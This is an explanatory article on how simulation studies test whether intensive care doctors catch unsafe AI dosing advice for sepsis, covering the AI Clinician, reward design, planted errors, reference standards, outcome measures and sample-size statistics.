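# Safety of human-AI decision-making in intensive care: what simulation studies show

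## What do intensive care doctors decide with AI advice, and why study it in simulation?

In human-AI decision-making in intensive care, a computer system makes a recommendation about a critically ill patient, such as a drug dose, and a clinician decides whether to follow it. The clinician serves as the safeguard and should notice and reject a harmful dose. Researchers have studied whether clinicians notice harmful recommendations, largely in simulations that use written cases or mannequins instead of real patients. Much of this work concerns sepsis and two treatments for it, intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

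### The unit and the people in it

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Ventilators support breathing, pumps continuously deliver drugs into the veins, and monitors constantly display heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. A single patient can generate thousands of measurements a day, according to a review by Bose, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*. Nurses watch the patient around the clock, keep the records and are often the first to notice when the patient gets worse.

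Doctors examine the patient, read the chart and set the treatment. In Britain, where several of the studies below took place, the most senior doctor is the consultant (an attending in the United States), followed by the specialist registrar (a fellow) and the senior house officer (a resident). A junior doctor who is unsure can escalate, which means asking a senior colleague for an opinion before acting, and a consultant can ask another consultant. AI advice adds another opinion but has no authority of its own, and the doctor usually still makes the decision.

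### Sepsis, and why nobody knows the right dose

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. It is a leading cause of death, though estimates of how many people it kills differ widely. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, gives 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, write that sepsis affects up to 50 million people a year and kills a fifth of them. That is up to 10 million deaths, about half the review's figure.

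In severe sepsis, the blood vessels widen and leak. Blood pressure drops, and the kidneys, brain and gut receive too little blood. Doctors have two main ways to restore blood flow while antibiotics treat the infection. Fluid, usually a salt solution dripped into a vein, gives the heart more to pump. A vasopressor, most often noradrenaline (norepinephrine in the US), tightens the vessels, which raises blood pressure.

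Both fluids and vasopressors can do harm if doctors give too little or too much. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid seeps into the lungs and tissues, where it makes breathing harder and impedes oxygen delivery. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Africa in which aggressive fluid treatment was associated with worse breathing and more deaths, though hospitals there had fewer means of monitoring and supporting patients than an ICU in a rich country. Too little vasopressor leaves blood pressure low, while too much can cut off circulation to the fingers and bowel. It also makes the heart pump against greater resistance, which is especially dangerous when an infection has damaged the heart valves and made them leak.

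Official guidance limits the options but leaves some decisions to the doctor. The main international advice is the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, most recently updated in 2026. For patients in shock or with poor blood flow to the organs, the panel suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kilograms. It rates the certainty of the evidence as low. If blood flow is still poor after that, it suggests giving further fluid either generously or sparingly, depending on the patient. It recommends noradrenaline as the first vasopressor and an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat), but suggests a target of 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over.

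A blood pressure target doesn't determine how much fluid or vasopressor to give. Two doctors can both follow the guidelines and reach 65 mm Hg in the same patient, one with more fluid and the other with more noradrenaline. Large trials have not shown which approach is better. Nguyen and colleagues describe one trial in intensive care, in which restricting fluid did not reduce deaths, and another in emergency departments, in which earlier vasopressors with less fluid led to about the same mortality as a fluid-heavy approach. But these trials compare averages, so they would also show no difference if extra fluid helped some patients and harmed others equally. Nor can a doctor give the same patient both treatments and compare the results. A later trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, gives some reason to think that tailoring treatment helps. Its doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation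 responded to it, and patients treated this way needed organ support for a shorter time.

Doctors make this high-stakes decision many times a day, but they vary widely in what they choose and there is no agreed answer. This creates an opportunity for machine learning, but it also makes the safety of its advice hard to judge.

### How the AI Clinician learns a dose

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London introduced in 2018. They trained it on the records of 17,083 ICU patients from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of American hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices lead to the highest total score.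 A chess program can learn by playing millions of games, but the AI Clinician can't experiment on septic patients, so it learns from what doctors have already done.

The developers first cut each patient's stay into time steps. Four hours is the usual length, as Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, point out. For every step the program needs three things:

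- The **state** is the patient's condition at that moment, summarised from measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
- The **action** is the combination of fluid and vasopressor that the doctors gave during the step.
- The **reward** is a number that scores what happened next, with survival counting for the patient's treatment and death against it.

From many such sequences the program estimates a value, written $Q(s,a)$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is the total reward to expect if the patient gets that dose now and the best available doses afterwards:

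$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the state the patient moves into, and $a'$ ranges over the doses possible in that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In Q-learning, one common way of solving the equation, the program starts with arbitrary values, runs through the records repeatedly, and moves each value a little towards the right-hand side until the values settle. For a new patient, it recommends the action with the highest value in that patient's state.

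The doctor receives only a fluid rate in millilitres per hour and a vasopressor rate in micrograms per kilogram per minute. Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors the AI Clinician's doses without any range or measure of confidence. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a 2026 review, notes that the system gives no advice on steroids.

People choose the reward that the advice depends on, and a reward that looks sensible can still favour the wrong thing. *ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide to help clinicians read such studies, takes the example of OVISS, a reinforcement learning model for deciding when to add a second vasopressor. Its developers set the reward at −20 for a death and +1 whenever the noradrenaline dose came down, with a discount factor of 0.99. The guide objects that small rewards add up. A simple calculation supports this. On those two terms alone, a patient whose dose fell at twenty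 successive steps and who then died would score about 18.2 for the reductions and lose only 16.4 for the death after discounting, leaving a positive total. Such a course is unusual, and a real model has other parts.

The discount factor matters just as much. An event ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.1% at 0.5. A high value suits a doctor's concern with survival, but it also links each dose to a distant outcome that many other things influenced.

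Doctors give the most noradrenaline to the sickest patients, who die most often regardless of treatment. If the recorded measurements don't capture how sick a patient looked at the bedside, a program trained on old records may wrongly attribute the death to the drug. The choice of time steps can also cause errors. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial published in November 2026, found that forcing irregular bedside decisions into a fixed schedule can produce models that adapt poorly to any other timing. It also found that the usual tests on old data miss this fault if the developers have put the test data on the same schedule.

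Developers can screen for some dangers in advance. The Imperial College London group has tested AI systems on safety scenarios written by experts and compared the results with those of human clinicians. It has also shown that changing the reward used in training can improve a system's performance within set safety limits. The scenarios cover only the hazards that experts thought to include, so the doctor at the bedside has to catch any others.

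### Dose advice, warnings and chatbots in 2026

Dose advice is the least established kind of AI in sepsis care. A May 2026 review by Nguyen and colleagues found reinforcement learning and related methods promising for tailoring fluid treatment to individual patients, but judged most of the data retrospective and useful for suggesting hypotheses. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review, describes most ICU models as still in development or validation. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned an ongoing evaluation of the AI Clinician on new patients, but the evidence for its doses still comes mainly from old patient records.

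Hospitals already use several early-warning systems, which estimate the chance that a patient has sepsis or will soon develop it and alert the staff, but leave treatment to them. Nguyen and colleagues report that compliance with a national checklist of timed sepsis treatments rose from 68.4% to 78.3% when five emergency departments in one American health system combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote specialists. The study made the comparison with an earlier period, and the software arrived together with extra people, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed.

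A randomised test of a septic-shock alert was less encouraging. Scott and colleagues switched the alert on at different sites in random order, in a trial summarised in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026). The main measure of early treatment barely differed (39.0% against 38.9%), and the alert had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy also varies with the dataset, the care setting and how far ahead the model predicts.

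Doctors can also use chatbots built on large language models. A doctor types in a question or a case and gets a prose answer, which may cover diagnosis, tests and treatment at once. Each kind of AI tool fails differently, which matters for safety. A warning system can miss a patient or raise a false alarm, a dosing system can give a wrong number, and a chatbot can make one false statement that is easy to miss in a page of sound reasoning. A doctor who is good at catching one of these errors may not be good at catching the others.

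Clinicians may also want AI help with some decisions more than others. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), researchers asked five clinicians about a sepsis case. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine first steps, such as giving the initial fluid, and more open to it for continuing fluid treatment and choosing a vasopressor. Five people are very weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, doctors would most welcome AI advice on the decisions where they are least able to check it.

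### Two ways to go wrong, and one habit

Over-reliance means following AI advice that the doctor should have refused. For example, the system might propose a steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient who has sepsis from infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure is already high, and the doctor might set the pump accordingly. Nagendran and colleagues cite an example from outside intensive care, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners who received incorrect AI advice on a skin problem disagreed with it.

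Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which a doctor rejects advice they should have followed. For example, a patient has had several litres of fluid, their lungs are filling with fluid, and their blood pressure is still far below 65 mm Hg. The system recommends less fluid and more noradrenaline, but the doctor distrusts it and orders another litre.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. A doctor who reads "no change" on the screen and moves to the next bed, without checking a chart that shows urine output falling for three hours, shows automation bias even if "no change" turns out to be right. This habit leads to over-reliance when the advice is bad. But a doctor can also study the chart carefully, reason badly and follow bad advice, so researchers cannot infer automation bias from a wrong decision alone.

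Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. A doctor who refused every recommendation would never over-rely on the system but would also get no benefit from it. Researchers therefore have to observe how doctors respond to both good and bad advice to tell whether they are discerning or merely suspicious.

### Why the errors have to be planted

Testing the software alone cannot show how its use will affect patients. Festor and colleagues point to an alert for acute kidney injury that did well on past data but worsened patients' outcomes in real use. It is also hard to measure on a ward how often doctors catch dangerous advice. Deliberately displaying a harmful dose for a real patient would put the patient's life at risk if the doctor failed to notice. Waiting for the system to make a mistake is slow, and because nobody knows the best dose, it would often be unclear afterwards whether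 it had made one. Researchers also cannot have different doctors treat the same patient from the same starting point.

A simulation removes these obstacles. In their mock-ward study of 38 intensive care doctors, Festor and colleagues wrote the AI recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI. This let them decide in advance which doses would be unsafe and show each doctor the same cases. Specialists who took no part in the experiment checked beforehand that the cases and advice were believable. The doctors thought the system was real and had done well on past data, and they learned the truth at the end.

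Even when investigators plant errors in the AI's advice, the correct dose is still unknown. They can confidently call a dose unsafe only when it is extreme, so Festor and colleagues used gross overdoses and underdoses as their unsafe recommendations. They acknowledge that this could inflate the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stop. Smaller errors are harder to plant because experts may disagree about whether the dose is wrong, but they are also the errors a tired doctor would most easily let through.

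## How can a simulation show whether AI advice makes decisions safer?

To show whether AI advice makes doctors' decisions safer, a study needs a way to tell good decisions from bad ones and something to compare the advised decisions with. Counting the planted errors that doctors catch is not enough, because doctors who choose well with the AI might have chosen just as well without it. Researchers have met these two needs in different ways, partly because they use very different kinds of simulation.

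### Written cases, mock wards and computer models

In a vignette study, clinicians decide on written or on-screen patient cases. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) met 86 intensive care doctors in person or over a video call and showed them tables and graphs that resembled a British hospital's electronic records. The doctors chose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. Each doctor made 16 decisions, taking about 80 seconds for each, in a session of about 45 minutes. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a vignette study entirely online for *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They offered participants $75 each and collected complete answers from 228 American critical care physicians in about seven weeks. The physicians typically took 18 minutes.

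Vignettes are cheap and show every doctor the same patient, but the patient's condition never changes. A doctor on a ward who is unsure about fluid can give a little and watch what happens, while a vignette ends with the first choice. Vignettes also supply information, such as urine output, that somebody on a ward would have to think of checking. Researchers who use them have to assume that doctors treat a prepared summary much as they treat information they gathered themselves.

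Physical simulation relies less on that assumption because it puts the doctor in a mock ward with a mannequin, monitors and people playing staff. In Festor and colleagues' study, the doctor read a handover note and a paper chart, looked at a bedside monitor and could examine the mannequin. A researcher played the nurse and gave standard replies to questions. Because the doctors had to look for information, the investigators could track where they looked as well as what they prescribed. The investigators could also test whether a remark from the nurse changed a doctor's mind.

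Running a simulation like this takes a lot of people's time. Doctors have to travel to the simulation suite and take part one at a time, for about an hour each, while one researcher plays the nurse and another writes down the answers. The mock ward study had 38 doctors, a sixth of the number in the online study by Sivaraman and colleagues.

A mock ward is still artificial. Intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the nurse adjust the drugs to reach it, but in the simulation they had to name an hourly dose. They couldn't change the sedation or the antibiotics, they made only one round of decisions per patient, and they had no other patients to look after. Festor and colleagues defend the hourly doses by arguing that doctors who use dosing systems will have to think in doses, because that is what the systems produce. This is a fair defence of the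 format, but the simulation still lacked the interruptions of a real ward.

A newer format falls between the two. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, physicians held spoken consultations with a virtual patient that ran on the language model GPT-4o. The investigators instructed the model to answer only the physician's questions and never to reveal the diagnosis, so the physicians had to gather the information themselves. This format needs no mock ward or actor. However, the cases came from primary care, and a voice-only simulation would be a poor way to represent a sedated patient on a ventilator, who cannot speak.

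In a computational simulation, researchers run a model on a computer and assume how clinicians would behave; no clinician takes part. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), an example from emergency medicine, examines whether hiding an AI's weaker predictions would improve the joint performance of clinician and machine. It bases its simulated clinicians on earlier research and on feedback from one practising emergency physician, and lists the lack of responses from real clinicians among its limitations.

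Such a model can easily run through thousands of patients, but the behaviour it assumes for clinicians can determine the result. Suppose 2% of an AI's recommendations are harmful. If clinicians follow 10% of those, 2 harmful doses reach patients for every 1,000 recommendations, and if they follow 40%, 8 do. The calculation can't show which assumption is true. It can show how much depends on clinicians' vigilance, which is useful for deciding what to measure, but researchers still have to measure how often clinicians follow harmful recommendations.

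Tests of an AI on old patient records often score the AI's doses by themselves, which similarly assumes that doctors follow every one. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a protocol for a review of computer-based testing, criticizes developers for mostly reporting accuracy and related measures, which may miss what happens once a tool enters clinical work.

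Developers could use these methods in order of cost, from computer simulation to the mock ward, before involving any patients. Few seem to do so, at least in emergency medicine. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review from September 2026, found that only one of 20 studies had tested its tool in a simulation before live use. In that study, 14 physicians worked through vignettes with a tool that predicts aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The tool was good at telling patients with a tear from those without, but the physicians worried about too many alerts and disruption to their work. Testing the tool's accuracy alone would not have revealed these concerns.

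Testing AI advice on real wards would avoid the artificiality of a simulation but make comparison much harder. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, point out that the features missing from their mock ward, such as a patient who changes over time and a team to consult, also make a real hospital nearly impossible to standardise. An experiment there would need a prohibitively large sample. How closely doctors' behaviour in a simulation matches their behaviour at work has to be tested separately.

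### The same doctor twice, or different doctors

The simplest way to measure the effect of advice is to ask a person the same question before and after they see it. Shafti, Derks and Kay (2022) did this with hundreds of online workers in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*. Each worker made a numerical prediction, saw an AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. The change between the two answers measured the AI's influence. Festor and colleagues followed the same sequence in their mock ward.

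Comparing each doctor's doses before and after advice suits intensive care because doctors' first doses vary so much. Among the 19 mock-ward doctors whose eye movements Nagendran and colleagues analysed, the first fluid dose was on average 217 ml an hour away from the group's mean for that patient. A safe recommendation moved fluid doses by about 80 ml an hour. If only one of two groups of doctors had seen the advice, the investigators would have had to detect that shift among differences between doctors more than twice as large. Subtracting each doctor's first dose removes most of those differences.

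However, asking for a first answer can change the second one. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image, and the other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the first group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

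For findings with the clearest right answers, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. So a before-and-after study may make doctors look better at resisting bad advice than they would be on a ward where the AI's dose is already on the screen when they arrive. The evidence is thin, with 19 participants and small differences. The effect also nearly disappeared for findings that needed urgent care, the category closest to a vasopressor dose.

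Another weakness of a before-and-after design is that doctors give their second answer after thinking for longer as well as after seeing the advice. Some doctors would change a dose simply because someone asked them again. Festor and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice, so their data can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering.

A simulation can instead compare advised decisions with decisions made on the same case by clinicians who see no AI advice. In their 2023 vignette study, Nagendran and colleagues had every doctor decide on some patients with no advice, some with the AI's dose, some with the AI's dose and an explanation, and some with a chart of what other doctors had given. Half the doctors saw a given patient under one condition and the rest saw the same patient under another, so nobody had to decide on the same patient twice. Sivaraman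 and colleagues, by contrast, randomly assigned each physician to one of three styles of advice and withheld the advice on one randomly chosen case.

A good result with AI advice is hard to interpret unless the study also measures how well doctors decide without it. Suppose doctors with AI advice choose a good treatment in 60% of cases. The advice has improved their decisions if they manage 50% alone, but made them worse if they manage 70%. Sivaraman and colleagues also calculated how often the physicians would have chosen well if they had always followed the advice. If that figure were 80% here, doctors who improved from 50% to 60% would still be rejecting some good advice.

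A crossover study tests the same people under both conditions at different times. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI's help, in sessions 28 days apart. This design allows a comparison within each person, but people can drop out between sessions. Of the 68 students who enrolled, 17 missed the second session. Intensive care doctors would probably be harder to bring back because they work night shifts and changing rotas.

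### How often the AI is wrong, and who writes its answers

Investigators who plant errors in the AI's advice have to decide how many to include. In the mock ward, each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, so 76 of the 228 trials involved unsafe advice. The first recommendation was always safe so that the doctors would start with some trust in the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a similar design in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, where the supposed AI was right on the first 10 images and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

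A real system that was wrong a third of the time would not stay in use on a ward for long. The share of wrong advice in a simulation matters because people find rare things harder to spot. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports labelling experiments in which people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, when only 10% of the images contained a target, people missed more than half of the targets. These participants were labelling images rather than treating patients, but if doctors behave similarly, a study with many planted errors will overstate the share they would catch when errors are rare. It may also make doctors seem more suspicious of good advice than they would normally be.

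Making the errors as rare as they would be in reality is hardly practical. If 1% of recommendations were unsafe, the 228 trials in the mock ward would have contained about two unsafe recommendations. At that rate, each of the 38 doctors would have had to see 200 patients for the study to collect 76. Nagendran and colleagues report an average of 5.4 minutes per patient in the mock ward, so this would have taken each doctor 18 hours.

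Investigators also choose between a working AI's output and invented output. The 2023 vignette study used real doses from the AI Clinician. Experts picked half of its 24 patients to include some for whom the AI and the original doctors agreed about both drugs, some for whom they agreed about one, and some for whom they agreed about neither. Sivaraman and colleagues also used a working model. Real output contains the kinds of mistakes that a real system makes, but investigators have to accept whatever mistakes it contains. Many will be moderate mistakes that nobody can score with confidence.

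Invented output solves that problem, but its errors may be unlike any that a real system would make. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue that a simulated AI should copy the delays, expressions of uncertainty and failure modes of real clinical systems rather than be an idealised, cooperative stand-in. In the mock ward, the unsafe doses appeared with as much confidence as the safe ones. This is a fair imitation of a system that can't detect its own errors, but it is a harsher test than clinicians would face with a system that flags its uncertainty.

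Baltay and colleagues compromised by using a real classifier but selecting the X-rays so that it would be wrong on 15 of the 50. This works only if investigators already know which answers are wrong, and for sepsis doses they usually don't.

### Calling a dose unsafe when nobody knows the right one

Every score in these studies comes from comparing decisions with a reference standard, a judgement of which treatments are right and wrong. One approach is to define only the doses that are clearly wrong. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards of giving too little or too much of the two drugs. They then searched 984,269 decision points in American intensive care records for moments when a patient was at risk, and counted how often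 the doctors had taken the hazardous action.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous action | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 ml/hour or less | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 mcg/kg/min | 2.5% |
| Too little fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 54% |
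| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluid above 240 ml/hour | 37% |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Doctors use it as a rough guide to how full the circulation is, but Festor and colleagues themselves call it a poor one.

The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than the doctors for three of the hazards. For the lack of fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. In total, it made 20,079 hazardous choices and the doctors made 21,489. The investigators then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous action, a size chosen by trial and error, and its total fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors'. The estimated value of its treatment fell only from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the doctors scored about 0. That estimate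 depends on old records and on the reward the developers chose, so it is weak evidence that the safer version would treat patients well. The counts are more reliable, but they describe doses that a computer proposed without any doctor considering them.

The rules may count many acceptable decisions as unsafe, which would help explain the high percentages in the table. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the moments when it occurred. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure, so their doctors may have tolerated a low reading in someone who was otherwise fairly well. Some of the untreated patients were probably dying, although the investigators had tried to exclude such patients. Doctors may also raise blood pressure deliberately, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages, to keep blood flowing through narrowed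 arteries. Medicine has no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and the investigators repeated their comparison over a range of them.

A rule built from three or four numbers is therefore useful for screening a million doses, but it can't establish that a particular doctor is wrong about a particular patient. The mock-ward investigators based their unsafe doses on this earlier work, but they could judge a dose for a particular patient more reliably because they wrote the patients' charts. If a chart describes infected, leaking heart valves and a blood pressure that is already high, and mentions no brain haemorrhage, the usual reasons for a large dose of noradrenaline don't apply.

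The investigators meant most clinicians to find the unsafe doses inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensive care specialists confirmed the choices. Such agreement guards against one investigator's eccentric views, but less well against habits that a whole hospital shares. The specialists who piloted the scenarios came from the critical care research group at Imperial College London, the same institution as the investigators.

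A more ambitious method is to have experts rate every option. Sivaraman and colleagues had five sepsis experts score each available treatment without seeing the AI's output. Blinding matters because experts who have seen the AI's answer may shift their ratings towards it, and its output would then influence the standard used to judge it.

The knee X-ray study shows how much the measured benefit of AI help can depend on the scoring standard. Baltay and colleagues first scored their students against the labels in a public database, which had also supplied the AI's training labels. By that standard, AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. They then asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to grade. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference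 that could be due to chance. Much of the apparent benefit had come from the ambiguous images, on which students could be marked correct for agreeing with an AI trained on labels from the same database.

The new panel was not a very reliable standard itself. Before discussion, its members' agreement on the full grading scale was 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A knee X-ray shows whether arthritis is present, whereas experts on sepsis doses have to predict what a treatment would do, and there is no reason to expect them to agree more readily.

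### When a better AI would look wrong

All of these standards compare the AI with what doctors already believe, which is a problem if the AI is better than the doctors. Developers build dosing systems to improve on current care, so a successful system must sometimes recommend a dose that most doctors would not. Experts might label that dose unsafe. The study would then count a doctor's refusal as a success, even though it would have left a real patient worse off.

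Festor and colleagues raise this objection to their own mock-ward study. In what they call the "mysterious oracle dilemma", an AI may give better results on average but still be wrong at times, without giving doctors any context to tell when. They reply that doctors must think critically about whether a recommendation is reasonable. They also advise investigators to define unsafe decisions by using legal documents (to identify decisions for which the doctor could be liable), a panel's opinion, or both.

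That doesn't fully answer the objection, since courts and panels both lean on current practice. The size of the planted errors is a better answer. A steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaking valves and high blood pressure does harm through a well-understood mechanism, and it would take extraordinary evidence to show that it was good treatment. The 2022 safety study also offers some support, because it suggests that a system can depart from normal practice without appearing reckless. The AI Clinician's doses often differed from the doctors', yet it chose the four hazardous actions less often than they did.

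The objection stands for moderate departures. If an AI recommends starting noradrenaline two hours earlier and giving a litre less fluid, experts may dislike the plan, but they have no trial that proves it wrong. A simulation that uses expert opinion as its standard can show whether doctors catch gross errors, but it can't show that an AI is better than the experts, because agreeing with them earns the highest possible score.

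### What to count

The stop rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians say they would block if the system were about to carry them out. In the mock ward, Festor and colleagues asked about this separately from agreement, which the doctors rated on a five-point scale. A doctor may think a dose is too high but not dangerous enough to block. The question was hypothetical, however, because the doctors' answers had no effect on a pump, and in most hospitals the AI would not control the pump.

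The share of unsafe advice that doctors block has to be compared with the share of safe advice they block, because a doctor could block most unsafe doses just by blocking most doses. A doctor who blocks 90% of unsafe doses and 80% of safe ones is mostly blocking doses regardless of safety. A doctor who blocks 80% of unsafe doses and 10% of safe ones is much better at telling them apart, despite missing twice as many unsafe doses. Blocking a safe dose isn't always a mistake, though, because "safe" in the mock ward meant that a dose was not extreme, and a doctor could have had good reasons to prefer a different one.

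Festor and colleagues also measured escalation by asking the doctors, before and after they saw the advice, whether they wanted a senior or second opinion. The earlier answer is necessary because doctors often want help with a difficult patient anyway, and only the increase can be due to the AI. Some of the results count escalated unsafe doses together with those the doctors stopped, assuming that a senior doctor would most likely reject them. That is plausible for a gross overdose, but the simulation didn't test it because no senior doctor was there to review the dose.

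Sivaraman and colleagues measured the share of optimal decisions, those in which the physician chose a treatment with the panel's highest score. For each patient, one to four of the 14 to 16 options were optimal, so picking at random would succeed 6% to 29% of the time. This measures the quality of care more directly than a stop rate does, because it concerns the treatment the patient would receive. However, it is a crude measure of safety because a physician who picks the second-best treatment scores zero, as does one who picks a harmful treatment.

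None of these measures shows how far the advice pulled a dose. For that, researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it completely. Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.10 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline, the AI recommends 0.60, and the doctor settles on 0.18:

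$$\frac{0.18 - 0.10}{0.60 - 0.10} = \frac{0.08}{0.50} = 0.16$$

The patient's dose rose by 80%, even though a weight of 0.16 suggests that the doctor mostly disregarded the advice. If the AI had recommended 0.20 and the doctor had again settled on 0.18, the weight would have been 0.80 for the same prescription. A low weight after an unsafe recommendation is partly the result of extreme advice making the denominator large, and it can hide a substantial change in treatment.

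The formula is also unreliable when the advice is close to the doctor's first answer. If the doctor starts at 0.10, the AI recommends 0.11 and the doctor ends at 0.13, the weight is 3, although the dose changed by only 0.03. If the AI recommends exactly what the doctor had already chosen, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Studies that report weights should therefore also report the change in dose.

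### How many trials it takes

Suppose doctors see $n$ unsafe recommendations and stop them all. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the doctors may have been lucky. If they miss each unsafe dose with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

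Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 76 unsafe trials, as in the mock ward, a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.9%. If a system used across many hospitals produced 1,000 harmful doses, up to 39 could get past the doctors. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

The trials are also not independent when one doctor does several. A careless or trusting doctor who misses one unsafe dose is more likely to miss the next, so the second trial adds less information than a trial with a new doctor would. Let each doctor do $m$ trials, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two trials by the same doctor. The variance of a doctor's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each of them $\rho$ times the variance of a single trial. That makes it larger than it would be for independent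 trials by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. If $\rho$ is 0, every trial counts in full. If it is 1, each doctor always does the same thing, and the sample is only as large as the number of doctors. When they planned their study, Sivaraman and colleagues allowed for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. They were concerned with the quality of treatment choices and not with missed errors, but the range gives an idea of the size. For 76 trials without a failure, it would have these effects:

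| Who does the 76 trials | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Upper bound | Worth, if ρ = 0.4 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 doctors, one each | 76 trials | 3.9% | 76 trials | 3.9% |
| 38 doctors, two each | 69 trials | 4.3% | 54 trials | 5.5% |
| 19 doctors, four each | 58 trials | 5.1% | 35 trials | 8.7% |

A perfect record contains no information about $\rho$. Without any failures, the investigators can't see whether failures cluster in certain doctors, so they have to take the correlation from other research or guess it.

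The same correction applies when some doctors do fail. Festor and colleagues used a test for independent trials to compare proportions in the mock ward. If trials by the same doctor had a correlation of 0.4, the true margin of error would be about 18% wider than under independence for the two unsafe trials per doctor, which is tolerable, but nearly 50% wider for the four safe trials. Sivaraman and colleagues avoided the problem by using a statistical model that allows for differences between physicians and between cases.

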